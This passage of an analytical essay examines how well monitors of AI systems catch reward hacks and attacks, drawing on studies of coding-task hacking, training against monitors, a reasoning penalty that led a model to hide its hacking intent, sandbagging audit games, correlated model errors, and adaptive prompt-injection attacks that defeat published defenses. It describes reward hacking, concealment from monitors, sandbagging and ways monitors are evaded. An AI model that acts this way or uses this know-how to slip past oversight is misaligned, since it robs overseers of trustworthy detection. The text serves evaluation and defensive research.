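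Baker and colleagues could measure recall only because both hacks contained text that a simple search could find. The monitor also flagged rarer hacks that exploited a weakness in a particular task, such as writing placeholder code where the tests were poor. Nobody had a complete list of those, so the monitor's recall on them is unknown. The researchers said they had found few hacks that the monitor missed, but they had not yet looked for them systematically.

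The 95% therefore applies to two hacks so common that people would probably have found them without a monitor. The researchers noticed the first at the same time as the monitor detected it. They didn't report a false positive rate, which makes the figures hard to compare with those of other studies. They also didn't run the monitor on staged hacks, so we don't know whether such a test would have predicted the monitor's recall.

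### The same monitor on different models' hacks

*It's Just a Small Weapon*, the November 2026 study of character-trained models, allows a more controlled comparison because it applied the same monitors and thresholds to hacks by different models. The researchers trained versions of gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations. They then trained the original model and two of these versions on coding tasks that rewarded hacking. All three learned to hack. On one benchmark, Impossible-LiveCodeBench, the original model's hack rate rose from 3% to 38%, and the two character-trained models reached 52% and 13%.

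The benchmark consists of coding problems whose tests contradict the task. No correct solution can pass these tests, so the researchers counted every pass as a hack without needing a grader. A second benchmark, Impossible-SWEbench, applies the same idea to larger pieces of software. The hacks are less natural than those in OpenAI's run because the researchers deliberately chose training tasks that rewarded hacking, but they didn't prompt the model to hack.

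Three Claude models of different sizes served as monitors, scoring each transcript from 1 to 10. The researchers set each threshold at a 2% false positive rate, using successful solutions to the unaltered problems. They had 187 of these solutions for Impossible-LiveCodeBench and 596 for Impossible-SWEbench, so the threshold depended on about four transcripts for the first and about 12 for the second. The actual false positive rates could therefore differ noticeably from 2%. But the same threshold applied to both groups of hacks, so this can't easily explain why a monitor caught far more of one group than the other.

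The 25-point gap in Claude Haiku 4.5's recall mentioned earlier (86% against 61%) was on Impossible-LiveCodeBench with the reasoning hidden. The two larger monitors caught most of the hacks on that benchmark, whichever model produced them. On Impossible-SWEbench, all three monitors caught a smaller share of the 428 hacks by the character-trained models than of the 332 by the original model.

Character training might have made the hacks themselves less obvious, or it might have led the models to hack on tasks where hacks are harder to spot. To separate these explanations, the researchers looked at the 70 Impossible-SWEbench tasks that every model had hacked. On those tasks, each monitor caught about the same share of both groups' hacks, so most of the gap on that benchmark came from differences in which tasks the models hacked. Such differences are a plausible but untested explanation for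 the 25-point gap on Impossible-LiveCodeBench, where the researchers did not report the same check.

This result is a problem for a developer who collects natural hacks from one model and uses them to test a monitor for the next. The new model may use the same methods but hack on different tasks, and that alone can change the monitor's recall.

Access to the reasoning mattered much less here than in OpenAI's run. It did not change the two larger monitors' recall. It raised Haiku 4.5's recall on Impossible-LiveCodeBench but lowered it on Impossible-SWEbench. Newer monitors may be better at understanding code without an explanation, but the two studies also used different agents and tasks, so the cause is unclear.

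### Training against a monitor

In these two training runs, a flag from the monitor did not lower the model's score. Wong and colleagues studied training in which it does. They used three environments: the coding problems, the biographies, and a medical chat in which patients suggest a diagnosis and the model earns partial credit for agreeing with a wrong one. They ran each experiment ten times, shuffling the data differently each time.

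Before training, the monitors were tested on labeled answers, including hacks from earlier runs without a monitor. The same model had produced these hacks on the same kind of task without being prompted to hack, so the test was more realistic than most tests that use self-generated attacks.

On the coding problems, Qwen3 235B, a prompted monitor, had caught 67% of the hacks at a 3.5% false positive rate. That didn't predict the outcome when Wong and colleagues used the monitor to impose penalties, as the model being trained still learned to hack in most runs. In the three runs where they checked the monitor's accuracy, it fell by 43%.

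They then gave answers from those three runs to three other monitors that had not been used in the training. The monitors' accuracy fell by 30% to 34%. The confidence intervals are wide, but even at their lower ends, the drops are 12% to 19%. The hacks had become harder for monitors in general to catch, not just for the one used to impose the penalties.

One of those three, GLM 5.1, had 67% recall at a 4.2% false positive rate in the static test before training, almost the same recall as Qwen3 235B. But it lost less accuracy than Qwen3 235B when Wong and colleagues trained models against it. After training, they closed the loophole and tested how many problems the models could solve honestly. The models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4%, and those trained against Qwen3 235B solved 12.7%. The static test did not reveal this difference. The researchers caution that they would need to test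 more monitors to be sure that more capable ones generally hold up better.

Recall dropped most clearly in the biography environment, where a probe caught 68% of the hacks in the earlier test but only about 30% of those that emerged during training. The 68% was already a weak result, since at that threshold the probe also flagged 32% of the answers that weren't hacks. If that false positive rate stayed the same, the probe was no more likely to flag a hack than a non-hack by the time hacking rose sharply. The researchers had dropped flagged biographies from training instead of penalizing them, so the model learned only from the ones the probe didn't flag.

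Low recall beforehand didn't always mean a monitor would fail, either. In the medical chat, a prompted monitor had caught only 14% of hacks, but using it to impose penalties still reduced hacking somewhat.

To investigate why accuracy was such a poor guide, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors with accuracies of 70% and 90% suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate in the test. When errors are random, every hack has the same chance of being caught, so m(x) is the same for all hacks and R_P equals R_Q whatever hacks training produces. A real monitor catches some hacks more reliably than others, and training can favor the ones it misses.

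In one experiment, even the order of the training problems affected a probe's scores. The researchers trained the probe on hacks from three runs, then repeated those runs with the probe imposing penalties, and its scores did not drift. They then tried seven new runs that differed only in their random seed, which mainly changes the order of the problems. The probe still suppressed hacking well, but training shifted the model's activations enough to lower the probe's scores by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1.

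All these results come from one small model that did not write out its reasoning, and each environment had a single known loophole. A larger model could find more varied hacks, and a monitor that can read the model's reasoning has more evidence, so the drops may not be the same size in frontier training. But the results show that a test on natural hacks can overestimate how many hacks a monitor will catch if the next training run penalizes what the monitor flags.

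### A mistaken penalty on reasoning

A penalty can also change the evidence a monitor sees. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) described a training run in which Google had accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model.

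During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause.

These figures limit what some monitors could have caught, although Google was not measuring a monitor's recall. A monitor that relied only on the model admitting to a hack could have caught at most 88.8% of hacks at the start and 63.6% at the end. If the developer had tested that monitor throughout on a fixed set of attacks whose reasoning stated an intention to cheat, the monitor's measured recall would have stayed the same. A developer who looked only for hacking terms would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

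Baker and colleagues had found a similar effect in a separate experiment with a less advanced model. They deliberately based part of the model's reward on a monitor of its reasoning. A small amount of this training helped, but with more, the model kept hacking and stopped revealing its intention in its reasoning.

In the frontier run, the developers didn't penalize the model, but they did fix the flaws that the monitor helped them find. Baker and colleagues also suggested that if a developer fixes only those flaws, the remaining ones are those whose hacks the monitor misses, and further training may push the model toward them. They had not seen evidence of this effect, but it would be hard to see because the monitor would by definition not flag those hacks.

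### Why test attacks can be harder to catch

There is also good reason to think that self-generated attacks understate recall. If training doesn't penalize the model for being caught, subtle hacks have no advantage over obvious ones. Training tends to reinforce the first exploit that works reliably, which is often a simple one, and the model then repeats it across tasks.

In the same experimental setting, but without the monitor in the reward, Baker and colleagues let a model edit the tests it had to pass, although it was instructed not to. The recall of a GPT-4o monitor that read only the model's reasoning rose to nearly 100% during training. This happened because the model became more open about what it was doing; the monitor was unchanged. Recall measured early in that run would have underestimated recall on later hacks.

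Test attacks are often subtle by design, as in TRACE and in METR's side-task experiment. The typical HackBench transcript has only one hacking command, though Li and colleagues included some with as many as 383.

A monitor is much more likely to flag a transcript when the hacking is repeated. Suppose a monitor has a 30% chance of detecting each hacking command. If these chances are independent, it will flag 30% of transcripts with one such command and 97% of those with ten. In practice it would flag fewer than 97%, because a monitor that misses a hack once will often miss it again.

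Repetition across transcripts also helps a developer who wants to find and fix a flaw in the training environment. A monitor with 40% recall on a hack would miss ten independent cases in a row only 0.6% of the time. Once it has flagged one case, a person can investigate and search for the rest. Recall that is too low to block individual attacks may therefore be enough to discover a widespread hack.

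Testers can also make a set harder by filtering it. Suppose a monitor catches a share r of the attacks that a red team writes. The red team finds the caught ones uninteresting and discards a share d of them. Recall on the remaining attacks is

r × (1 − d) / (1 − r × d)

If a monitor catches 80% of attacks and the red team discards half of the caught ones, measured recall falls to 67%. If it discards 90% of them, measured recall falls to 29%. Such a set is useful for finding a monitor's weaknesses, but 29% would be too low a forecast for hacks that have not gone through a similar filter.

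The same formula applies when training removes some of the hacks a monitor catches, except that the natural hacks are now the ones filtered. If a monitor would catch 80% of hacks in a run without penalties, and penalties eliminate 90% of the hacks it would catch, its recall on the remaining hacks is 29%, though an unfiltered test set would still give 80%.

Natural hacks may seem blatant partly because researchers can measure recall only on hacks they can identify. The easiest to identify are those that contain recognizable text, edit a test file or pass an impossible test, and these may also be the easiest for a monitor to catch. Baker and colleagues reported that, in their experience, models found more complex and harder-to-detect hacks as OpenAI scaled up training. The case that self-generated attacks understate a monitor's recall is therefore convincing for simple, widespread hacks, but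 much less so for rare ones that may have gone unnoticed.

### Which error to expect

Whether a self-generated test set understates or overstates recall depends largely on how strongly its attacks and the real hacks were each selected to evade the monitor. It will probably understate recall if its attacks were written to be subtle or kept because they got through, and the real hacks come from a model trained without any penalty for being caught. Recall will probably be overstated if the self-generated attacks are obvious, for example because the model mentions its instructions, and the real hacks come from a run that penalized or dropped whatever the monitor flagged. Earlier training against a similar monitor could also lead to overstated recall, given how much accuracy the three uninvolved monitors lost.

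Many real cases involve both kinds of selection. A developer may test on carefully hidden attacks and then deploy a model whose training included several rounds of fixes for detected hacks. Using hidden attacks tends to make the catch rate lower in the test than in deployment, while the fixes tend to make it higher, because the hacks that remain are the ones that went undetected. There is no way to tell from first principles which effect is stronger.

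Very little evidence settles the question directly. To isolate the effect of an attack's origin, a study would have to run one monitor at one threshold on both self-generated and natural hacks, preferably of the same kind, by the same model and on the same tasks. None of the studies in this section did this. Baker and colleagues measured recall only on hacks that arose in training. *It's Just a Small Weapon* compared hacks by different models after the same kind of training, and Wong and colleagues compared runs with and without a monitor. Google's figures don't include recall.

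MALT and HackBench contain both kinds, but their published results don't allow this comparison. Cooney and colleagues came closest by testing probes on prompted and trained lies. However, researchers produced both sets on purpose, and the sets differed in subject as well as origin.

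## When attackers and defenders share people, models and data

In a control evaluation, a red team supplies attacks, a blue team supplies the monitor, and the developer treats the result as evidence of safety. The two teams often work for the same company, use the same models and exchange ideas. The same influences may therefore have shaped both the monitor and the attacks, which makes an unrepresentative test set more misleading.

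To see why, let v(x) = P(x)/Q(x), which is how overrepresented attack x is in the test compared with real use. If every test attack could also occur in real use, then

R_P − R_Q = Cov(v, m)

where Cov is the covariance across real attacks. It is positive if the monitor tends to catch the attacks that the test overrepresents, negative if it tends to miss them, and zero if the two are unrelated. A red team with no connection to the monitor's builders would still produce an odd mix of attacks, but the oddities would be less likely to line up with what the monitor catches.

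Four kinds of sharing between attackers and defenders can make the attacks match what the defense anticipates. The same people may imagine the threats and design the defense, the same family of models may produce the attacks and judge them, attacks used to tune the monitor may also be used to test it, and the defender may decide when the red team stops.

### One team's list of threats

Suppose real hacks come in ten equally common kinds, and a developer's staff think of six. They write a monitor prompt describing those six, and the monitor catches 90% of hacks of those kinds but only 40% of the rest. If the same staff write the test attacks and include only the six kinds they thought of, measured recall is 90%. Real recall is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.40, or 70%.

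Now suppose a second team, which has never spoken to the first, writes attacks of six kinds. If these are a random selection from the ten, on average 60% of them will be kinds the first team thought of, and the expected measured recall is the correct 70%. But people who have read the same papers tend to have the same ideas. If five of the second team's six kinds are also on the first team's list, measured recall is about 82%, so using different people has removed less than half of the error.

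A red team and a blue team that have never met can still miss the same hacks if both use the same published taxonomy. If the blue team lists the taxonomy's categories in the monitor's prompt and the red team writes attacks for each category, neither the prompt nor the attacks will cover a hack outside those categories.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Language models now often write the attacks, check whether the attacks succeeded, and monitor the transcripts. Using a different model for each job helps only if the models make different mistakes.

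Suppose two models each miss 10% of real attacks. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share of attacks that both miss is

0.1 × 0.1 + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.09ρ

If the two models' misses are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.5, then 5.5% get past both, and an attack that gets past one model has a 55% chance of getting past the other.

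The consequences depend on how the developer uses the second model. The developer might run both models as monitors and let either raise an alarm, or might use the second model to build the test set, discarding any attack it doesn't flag as misbehavior. With ρ at 0.5, the filtered test set keeps 90 of every 100 real attacks, and the monitor misses only 4.5 of those 90, or 5%.

| | Independent misses | ρ = 0.5 | Identical misses |
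|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that both models miss | 1% | 5.5% | 10% |
| Real recall with both as monitors | 99% | 94.5% | 90% |
| Measured recall of one monitor if the other model selects the test attacks | 90% | 95% | 100% |

The single monitor's real recall is 90% in every column. As the models' mistakes become more alike, using both gives less real protection, but the test result for one of them improves.

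There is good evidence that language models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm, which had 71 models, and 42% of the time on a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time, respectively.

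Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Other things being equal, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, but only by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Accuracy had a much larger effect on Helm, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

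These percentages don't carry over directly to monitors. A monitor gives one of two verdicts, so any two monitors that miss an attack have given the same wrong answer. The important question is how often they miss the same attacks. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that can answer it. They compare how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

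similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of cases, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. In the example with ρ at 0.5, the models agree on 91%. That is 9 percentage points above 82%, out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. For questions with more than two possible answers, the full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every answer.

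Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the adjustment for chance. If this trend has continued, replacing an old monitor with a more capable one may raise recall but also make the remaining misses more like those of other strong models.

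Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge free-form answers by 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this reflects accuracy, since a model that is often right will resemble a good judge, but the correlations still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. Kim and colleagues describe how this can happen with multiple-choice questions. A judge that would have given the same wrong answer marks it as correct, so it overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company.

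Both studies used exam questions and models that are now old, and Goel and colleagues say they have not shown that similarity causes the higher scores. The closest evidence about monitors comes from Wong and colleagues' training runs, where hacks that emerged under one monitor's penalties were also harder to catch for three monitors that played no part in the training. The size of ρ for today's monitors is unknown, but it is probably not zero.

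When a model writes the attacks instead of selecting them, a monitor from the same family could find them easier or harder to catch. It may recognize tricks that it would have chosen itself. But a model told to hide its misbehavior will pick something that looks innocent to it, and a related monitor may also judge it innocent. If a developer deploys agents and monitors from the same family, the test should use that pairing too, but the developer still needs another source for the list of attacks and for the labels.

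### Attacks that return as test cases

When a red team finds attacks that a monitor misses, the blue team improves the monitor until it catches them. The developer then adds those attacks to the collection used to test the next version. This is a sensible way to check that old weaknesses stay fixed, but recall on the collection becomes steadily less informative about how well the monitor catches new attacks.

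Suppose the monitor catches 98% of the attacks its builders have already worked on and 70% of new ones. If old attacks make up half of the test set, measured recall is 84%. If they make up 90%, it is 95%. Measured recall would therefore rise as old attacks became a larger share of the test set, even if recall on new attacks stayed at 70%.

Hiding the test attacks from the monitor's builders doesn't fully solve this if the builders can see the scores. Suppose they write twenty prompts that each have a true recall of 80%, test them all on the same 100 attacks, and keep the one that scores highest. If the prompts' errors are unrelated, that prompt will score about 87% by luck. Prompts for the same model usually share many errors, which makes the gain smaller, but the highest score will still tend to overstate the prompt's true recall.

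### Who ends the test

A developer who decides when the red team stops can also bias the result, even without meaning to. Suppose a monitor's true recall is 80% and the developer hopes for at least 90%. If the red team runs 100 attacks and the developer looks only at the end, measured recall will reach 90% by luck 0.6% of the time. If the developer instead checks it after every 20 attacks and stops as soon as it reaches 90%, the chance rises to about 23%. Nearly all of that 23% comes from the first check, when the estimate is least reliable.

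Stopping early also leaves out what the attackers would have learned with more time. If the monitor catches 95% of the first week's attacks and 75% of the fourth week's, a developer who ends the exercise after one week will report the higher figure. Choosing the end date in advance removes the bias of using the results to decide when to stop, but a date that is too early still makes the monitor look better than it would against more experienced attackers.

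The opposite bias is possible if the red team controls the ending, because it can keep going until it has a run of successes.

### A game with separated teams

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that removed several of these links, run by the UK AI Security Institute with Anthropic and the research organization FAR.AI. A red team of three or four people trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests. A blue team of about the same size had to work out which ones, while a referee enforced the rules. The blue team judged whole models, not individual transcripts, so the exercise doesn't measure a monitor's recall. But it does show how well detection methods worked when the people using them hadn't produced the misbehavior.

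The blue team had each model's weights, test transcripts and system prompts, and a smaller model it knew was honest. It did not know which models were sandbagging, how the red team had trained them or which public models they came from. The red team chose the tests. It could train its models against transcript-based methods it expected the blue team to use, but not against probes. It could also give any model harmless quirks that might cause false alarms.

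These rules kept the teams' knowledge separate, but the whole blue team and two of the four red-team members came from the Institute. The red team had also already seen what could set off a deception probe by mistake, and it used this knowledge against the probes, which made the blue team's task harder. Shared knowledge can deflate a result in this way when attackers use it to choose their attacks, but it inflates a result when it limits what they try.

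The teams first played a trial game in which the red team made only a token effort. The blue team relied mostly on reading transcripts and varying the prompts. It caught one of the two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other, and raised no false alarms about the three honest ones.

For the final game, the red team trained five new models, again two sandbagging and three honest. After 160 person-hours, the blue team had classified one of the five correctly. It suspected all three honest models and concluded that only Cedar, a sandbagging model, was fit for deployment. In a second phase, with another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

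If the blue team had kept testing its methods on the trial models, the methods would have continued to look fairly good. The fall in performance on the new models reflects more than their novelty, because the red team also deliberately made them more difficult. One of the trial models had learned from examples of a model following an instruction to underperform, and it sometimes made obviously intentional mistakes. The sandbagging models in the final game left fewer such signs and did not write about any intention to underperform, so a method that relies on finding a stated intention could not detect them.

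Taylor and colleagues tried ten detection methods, three of them only after the game, when everyone knew the answers. Deception probes were arguably the best method in the first phase. The blue team trained them much as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had, on simple contrasts between honest and dishonest statements. The probe's scores were clearly higher on Cedar than on the trusted model across many tests. The researchers later confirmed that the scores were generally lower when they turned the sandbagging off, so the probe was detecting something related to the misbehavior even though the transcripts never mentioned it.

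The results were much worse for Oak, the other sandbagging model, whose probe gave no higher scores when the model was sandbagging than when it was not. The red team's quirks also caused false alarms on Oak and on one of the honest models. Because the evidence was so mixed, the blue team relied little on the probes and missed Cedar in the first phase. After the game, the researchers tried probes trained specifically on examples of sandbagging. These did about as well, working on Cedar in only some tests and not helping with Oak.

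The most effective method was to train a model on one correct example from a test and see how much its score improved. This exposed Cedar in the second phase. It would have raised Oak's score by 35 points on the one test where Oak was sandbagging, but the blue team ran out of time before trying it there. Some honest models improved too, so the method can raise false alarms.

The game is better evidence that these methods can fail than of how often they fail, because there was only one blue team and the two games involved ten models. The red team trained the underperformance directly into its models, which may make it harder to detect than sandbagging that a model has to plan in its written reasoning. Sandbagging that arises without such training could be easier to catch, or harder if the model adapts to the investigation.

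### What an outsider doesn't know

An attack team kept separate from the defenders may know too little about the company's systems to test the monitor realistically. An AI agent working inside the company may have read much of its code and documentation, perhaps including the monitor's instructions, and may have seen which actions triggered a response. Outside testers without this knowledge may try attacks that such an agent would know to avoid, which makes measured recall too high. The company's own staff know the systems but may share their colleagues' assumptions about what could go wrong.

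Outsiders with generous access are probably the better compromise, because a company can explain its systems to a newcomer more easily than it can change its staff's assumptions. Outsiders will pick up some of those assumptions from the explanation, so it makes sense for them to write down their own ideas before they hear it.

According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring internal agents. Later, a METR employee and an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's. Both exercises uncovered new weaknesses. At Anthropic, the tester had substantial access to internal systems, and staff answered questions throughout (METR, 2026). Both companies already used synthetic attacks to assess their monitors, so these results suggest that the outsiders contributed something the companies' own tests lacked.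 They don't show how much those tests overstated recall, because a list of weaknesses isn't enough to estimate what share of real attacks would exploit them.

### How the EU handles this for banks

Financial regulators have also had to choose between insiders and outsiders. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires certain financial firms to undergo a simulated attack on their live systems, normally at least every three years. Under the text published by the Council of the EU, a firm may use its own staff as the attackers only if the authorities approve and have checked that the testers have enough resources and no conflicts of interest. Every third test must use outside testers, and the largest banks, which EU law classes as significant, must use them every time.

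According to a recital reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the rules allow insiders so that companies can use resources they already have. A company that uses insiders must still get its threat intelligence (research on who might attack it and how) from an outside provider, which directly addresses the problem of relying on one team's list of threats.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) requires an internal team to have a leader and at least two other members, all of whom have worked for the firm or its group's technology provider for the previous 12 months. A team that mixes insiders and outsiders counts as internal, so a firm can't meet the requirement for an external test by adding a consultant to its own team.

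The outside intelligence provider proposes attack scenarios, and the head of the firm's control team (the few staff who manage the test) selects at least three. The firm therefore keeps some influence over the attacks it faces, but it can't end the test alone, because the control team, the intelligence provider, the testers and the authority's test managers must all agree on when the active phase finishes. That phase lasts at least 12 weeks.

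The regulation also lets the control team give outside testers information or access, known as a leg-up, if they get stuck, so that they can continue with the next stage of the attack. An AI developer could use the same arrangement to find out what a monitor would catch if an attacker already had an insider's knowledge. It would need to report those attacks separately from the testers' unaided attempts, because the help makes them a different source.

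The firm's defenders aren't told that a test is taking place, because they might be more alert than usual if they knew. Secrecy is useful for AI developers too. An automated monitor doesn't become more alert, but its builders can adjust it before a test they know about.

The comparison is limited because a bank's test is meant to find weaknesses and train the defenders, and a handful of scenarios couldn't provide a useful estimate of recall. The rules also cover people and companies, not the models they use, so an outside red team could meet every independence condition and still write its attacks with the same language model that the developer uses as a monitor.

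## What happens when the attacker adapts to the monitor

In the EU's tests of banks, the attackers can change their plan when a defense stops them. Most tests of monitors don't allow this, because the developer collects a set of attacks once and runs it against each new version of the monitor. A real adversary who notices a block can revise the attack and try again.

### The worst case within a budget

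Treat each possible attacker a as a source, and let R(a) be the monitor's recall on the attacks that a eventually settles on. Let A(B) be all the attackers who can work within a budget B, which might be a number of attempts, hours of labor or an amount of computing power. Worst-case recall is the least that the monitor catches against any of them:

R_worst(B) = min R(a), over every attacker a in A(B)

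An attack counts only if it would achieve its aim, because anyone can get a harmless message past a monitor. The budget also has to specify what attackers know at the start. Otherwise the minimum would reflect an attacker who finds the monitor's one weakness by luck.

A monitor's recall on a static test set can be far higher than its recall against an attacker who adapts. Suppose a set contains 50 attacks of each of 20 kinds, and the monitor catches every attack of 19 kinds and none of the twentieth. Its recall on the set is 95%. An attacker who tries each kind in turn will find the weakness within 20 attempts and then use only that kind, so the monitor's recall on all later attacks is zero.

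Each attacker that a tester tries puts an upper limit on the worst case:

R_worst(B) ≤ R(a)

If a red team gets half of its final attacks past the monitor, worst-case recall at that budget is at most 50%. If the monitor catches all of them, the test shows only that worst-case recall is at most 100%, which is true of any monitor. A failed attack therefore proves only that this attack failed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) concludes that an experiment can fail to break a defense but can never prove it robust. Cryptographers can define security against every attacker with limited computing power and prove it under stated assumptions. Testers of a monitor that reads ordinary text have to search for attacks instead, so failing to find one is informative only if they searched seriously.

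Whether developers should measure the worst case depends on what happens to an attacker after a flagged attempt. If every new attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting through, an attacker has about an even chance of at least one success after 14 attempts, and a 95% chance after 60. Suspending accounts at the first flag makes it harder to keep trying. If an AI agent's first alarm leads to an investigation, the agent may get only one attempt, and average recall on the attacks such agents would really try is then closer to what the developer needs. But if the agent's training penalized whatever a similar monitor flagged, it may already have learned how to avoid being flagged.

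### Broken defenses for image classifiers

Researchers studying image classifiers learned how misleading a failed attack can be. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner examined ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples, which are inputs (here, images) altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. The detectors did the same job as a monitor, and Carlini and Wagner got past all ten by designing attacks for each one.

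A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied nine defenses from a single conference. Seven relied on spoiling the gradient, a calculation that shows which small changes to an image will help fool the classifier. Standard attacks follow the gradient, so they failed, although images that would fool the classifier still existed. The researchers broke six of these defenses completely and the seventh partly by searching for such images in other ways. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defenses, whose designers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks but had not adapted the attacks well enough.

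Designers in this literature repeatedly make similar mistakes that make a defense look stronger than it is. Some used a search too weak to find attacks that existed. Others attacked the classifier but ignored the detector guarding it, or stopped after too few steps. Testing with a static set effectively combines all these mistakes, because the tester doesn't search for attacks, doesn't use knowledge of the monitor, and tries each attack only once.

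### Twelve defenses for language models

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions applied the lesson to language models by attacking twelve recent defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original evaluations found attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses. Four of the twelve are classifiers that filter suspicious text, so they are monitors in the usual sense. Two more, MELON and Data Sentinel, raise an alarm when a hidden check fails. The other six change the model's prompt or its training.

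The table shows how well seven of these defenses protected an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a template from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks for agents. The automated search could query the defended system up to 800 times and revise its attacks based on the responses. The figure for the search is the share of scenarios in which it found at least one successful attack.

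| Defense | Type | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the automated search | Ordinary tasks the agent completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 39% |
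| MELON | Hidden check | 0% | 89% | 58% |

The other five defenses did no better. The MetaSecAlign paper reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against its model, which was trained to resist prompt injections. The search succeeded 96% of the time. For the remaining four defenses, Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to attack. It succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. The Data Sentinel paper reported almost no missed attacks, but the trained attacker got past Data Sentinel every time.

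PIGuard held up best, but it cut the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed by about half. It might have stopped fewer attacks with a threshold loose enough for practical use.

The choice of agent could also hide the problem. When the agent ran on GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked, even with no defense. A developer who relied on it would have given all seven defenses a perfect score without learning whether any of them worked. The search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defense and in 47% to 81% with one.

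These experiments also show how much the old mistakes matter. On Llama 3.3 70B, the fixed attack got past MELON 23% of the time. The search reached 76% without being told how MELON works, and 95% when the attacking model was told. The better search accounted for most of the difference, and knowledge of the defense for the rest. Against MELON on GPT-5 Mini, in scenarios where the search succeeded, the first success took a median of 110 queries, so a tester who stopped after 100 would have missed more than half of the eventual successes.

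Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and the search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each one, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors people, because many of them worked on each scenario and the search had one run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two had lower success rates than the search.

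The competition shows how much the average and the worst case can differ. Competitors beat every challenge in the study, including one in which 11.1% of submissions succeeded against an unprotected agent and only 0.4% succeeded against the same agent protected by MELON. If those submissions were kept as a static test set, the protected agent would appear to resist 99.6% of attacks. That figure is accurate for the set, but it is an average that includes many attempts by beginners.

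The twelve defenses are not a random sample, and Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each one. They left out designs in which an agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted text, because their attacks would have failed in most of the scenarios. Those designs suit only some tasks. Three of the four filters are small classifiers of an older type, which are probably easier to fool than a large prompted monitor. The study shows that a near-zero success rate for fixed attacks is very weak evidence that a monitor will withstand an adaptive attacker, though it doesn't show that every monitor will fail against one.

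### A smaller gap in a later comparison

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) measured the same gap for seven defenses on two small open models. For each defense, it compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful of six adaptive attacks. The average success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on Qwen3-4B and by 11.5 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B, an average rise of 15.8 points across the two models.

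He and colleagues measured the two figures on different sets of cases. They ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but, to save computing costs, ran the adaptive attacks on only 40, which they call a vulnerable subset. If those 40 were easier to attack by any method, as the name suggests, adaptation accounts for only part of the rise. The small number of cases also makes the results for individual defenses imprecise. A success rate near 40% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

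The gap may therefore be smaller than 15.8 points on these models, while Nasr and colleagues often found a gap of 70 points or more. The models, attacks and ways of counting success all differed, so neither study gives developers a standard correction. Both found that fixed attacks can be a bad guide to which defense is better. In the later study, fixed attacks had some of their lowest success rates against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, but adaptive attacks on these defenses succeeded up to half the time.

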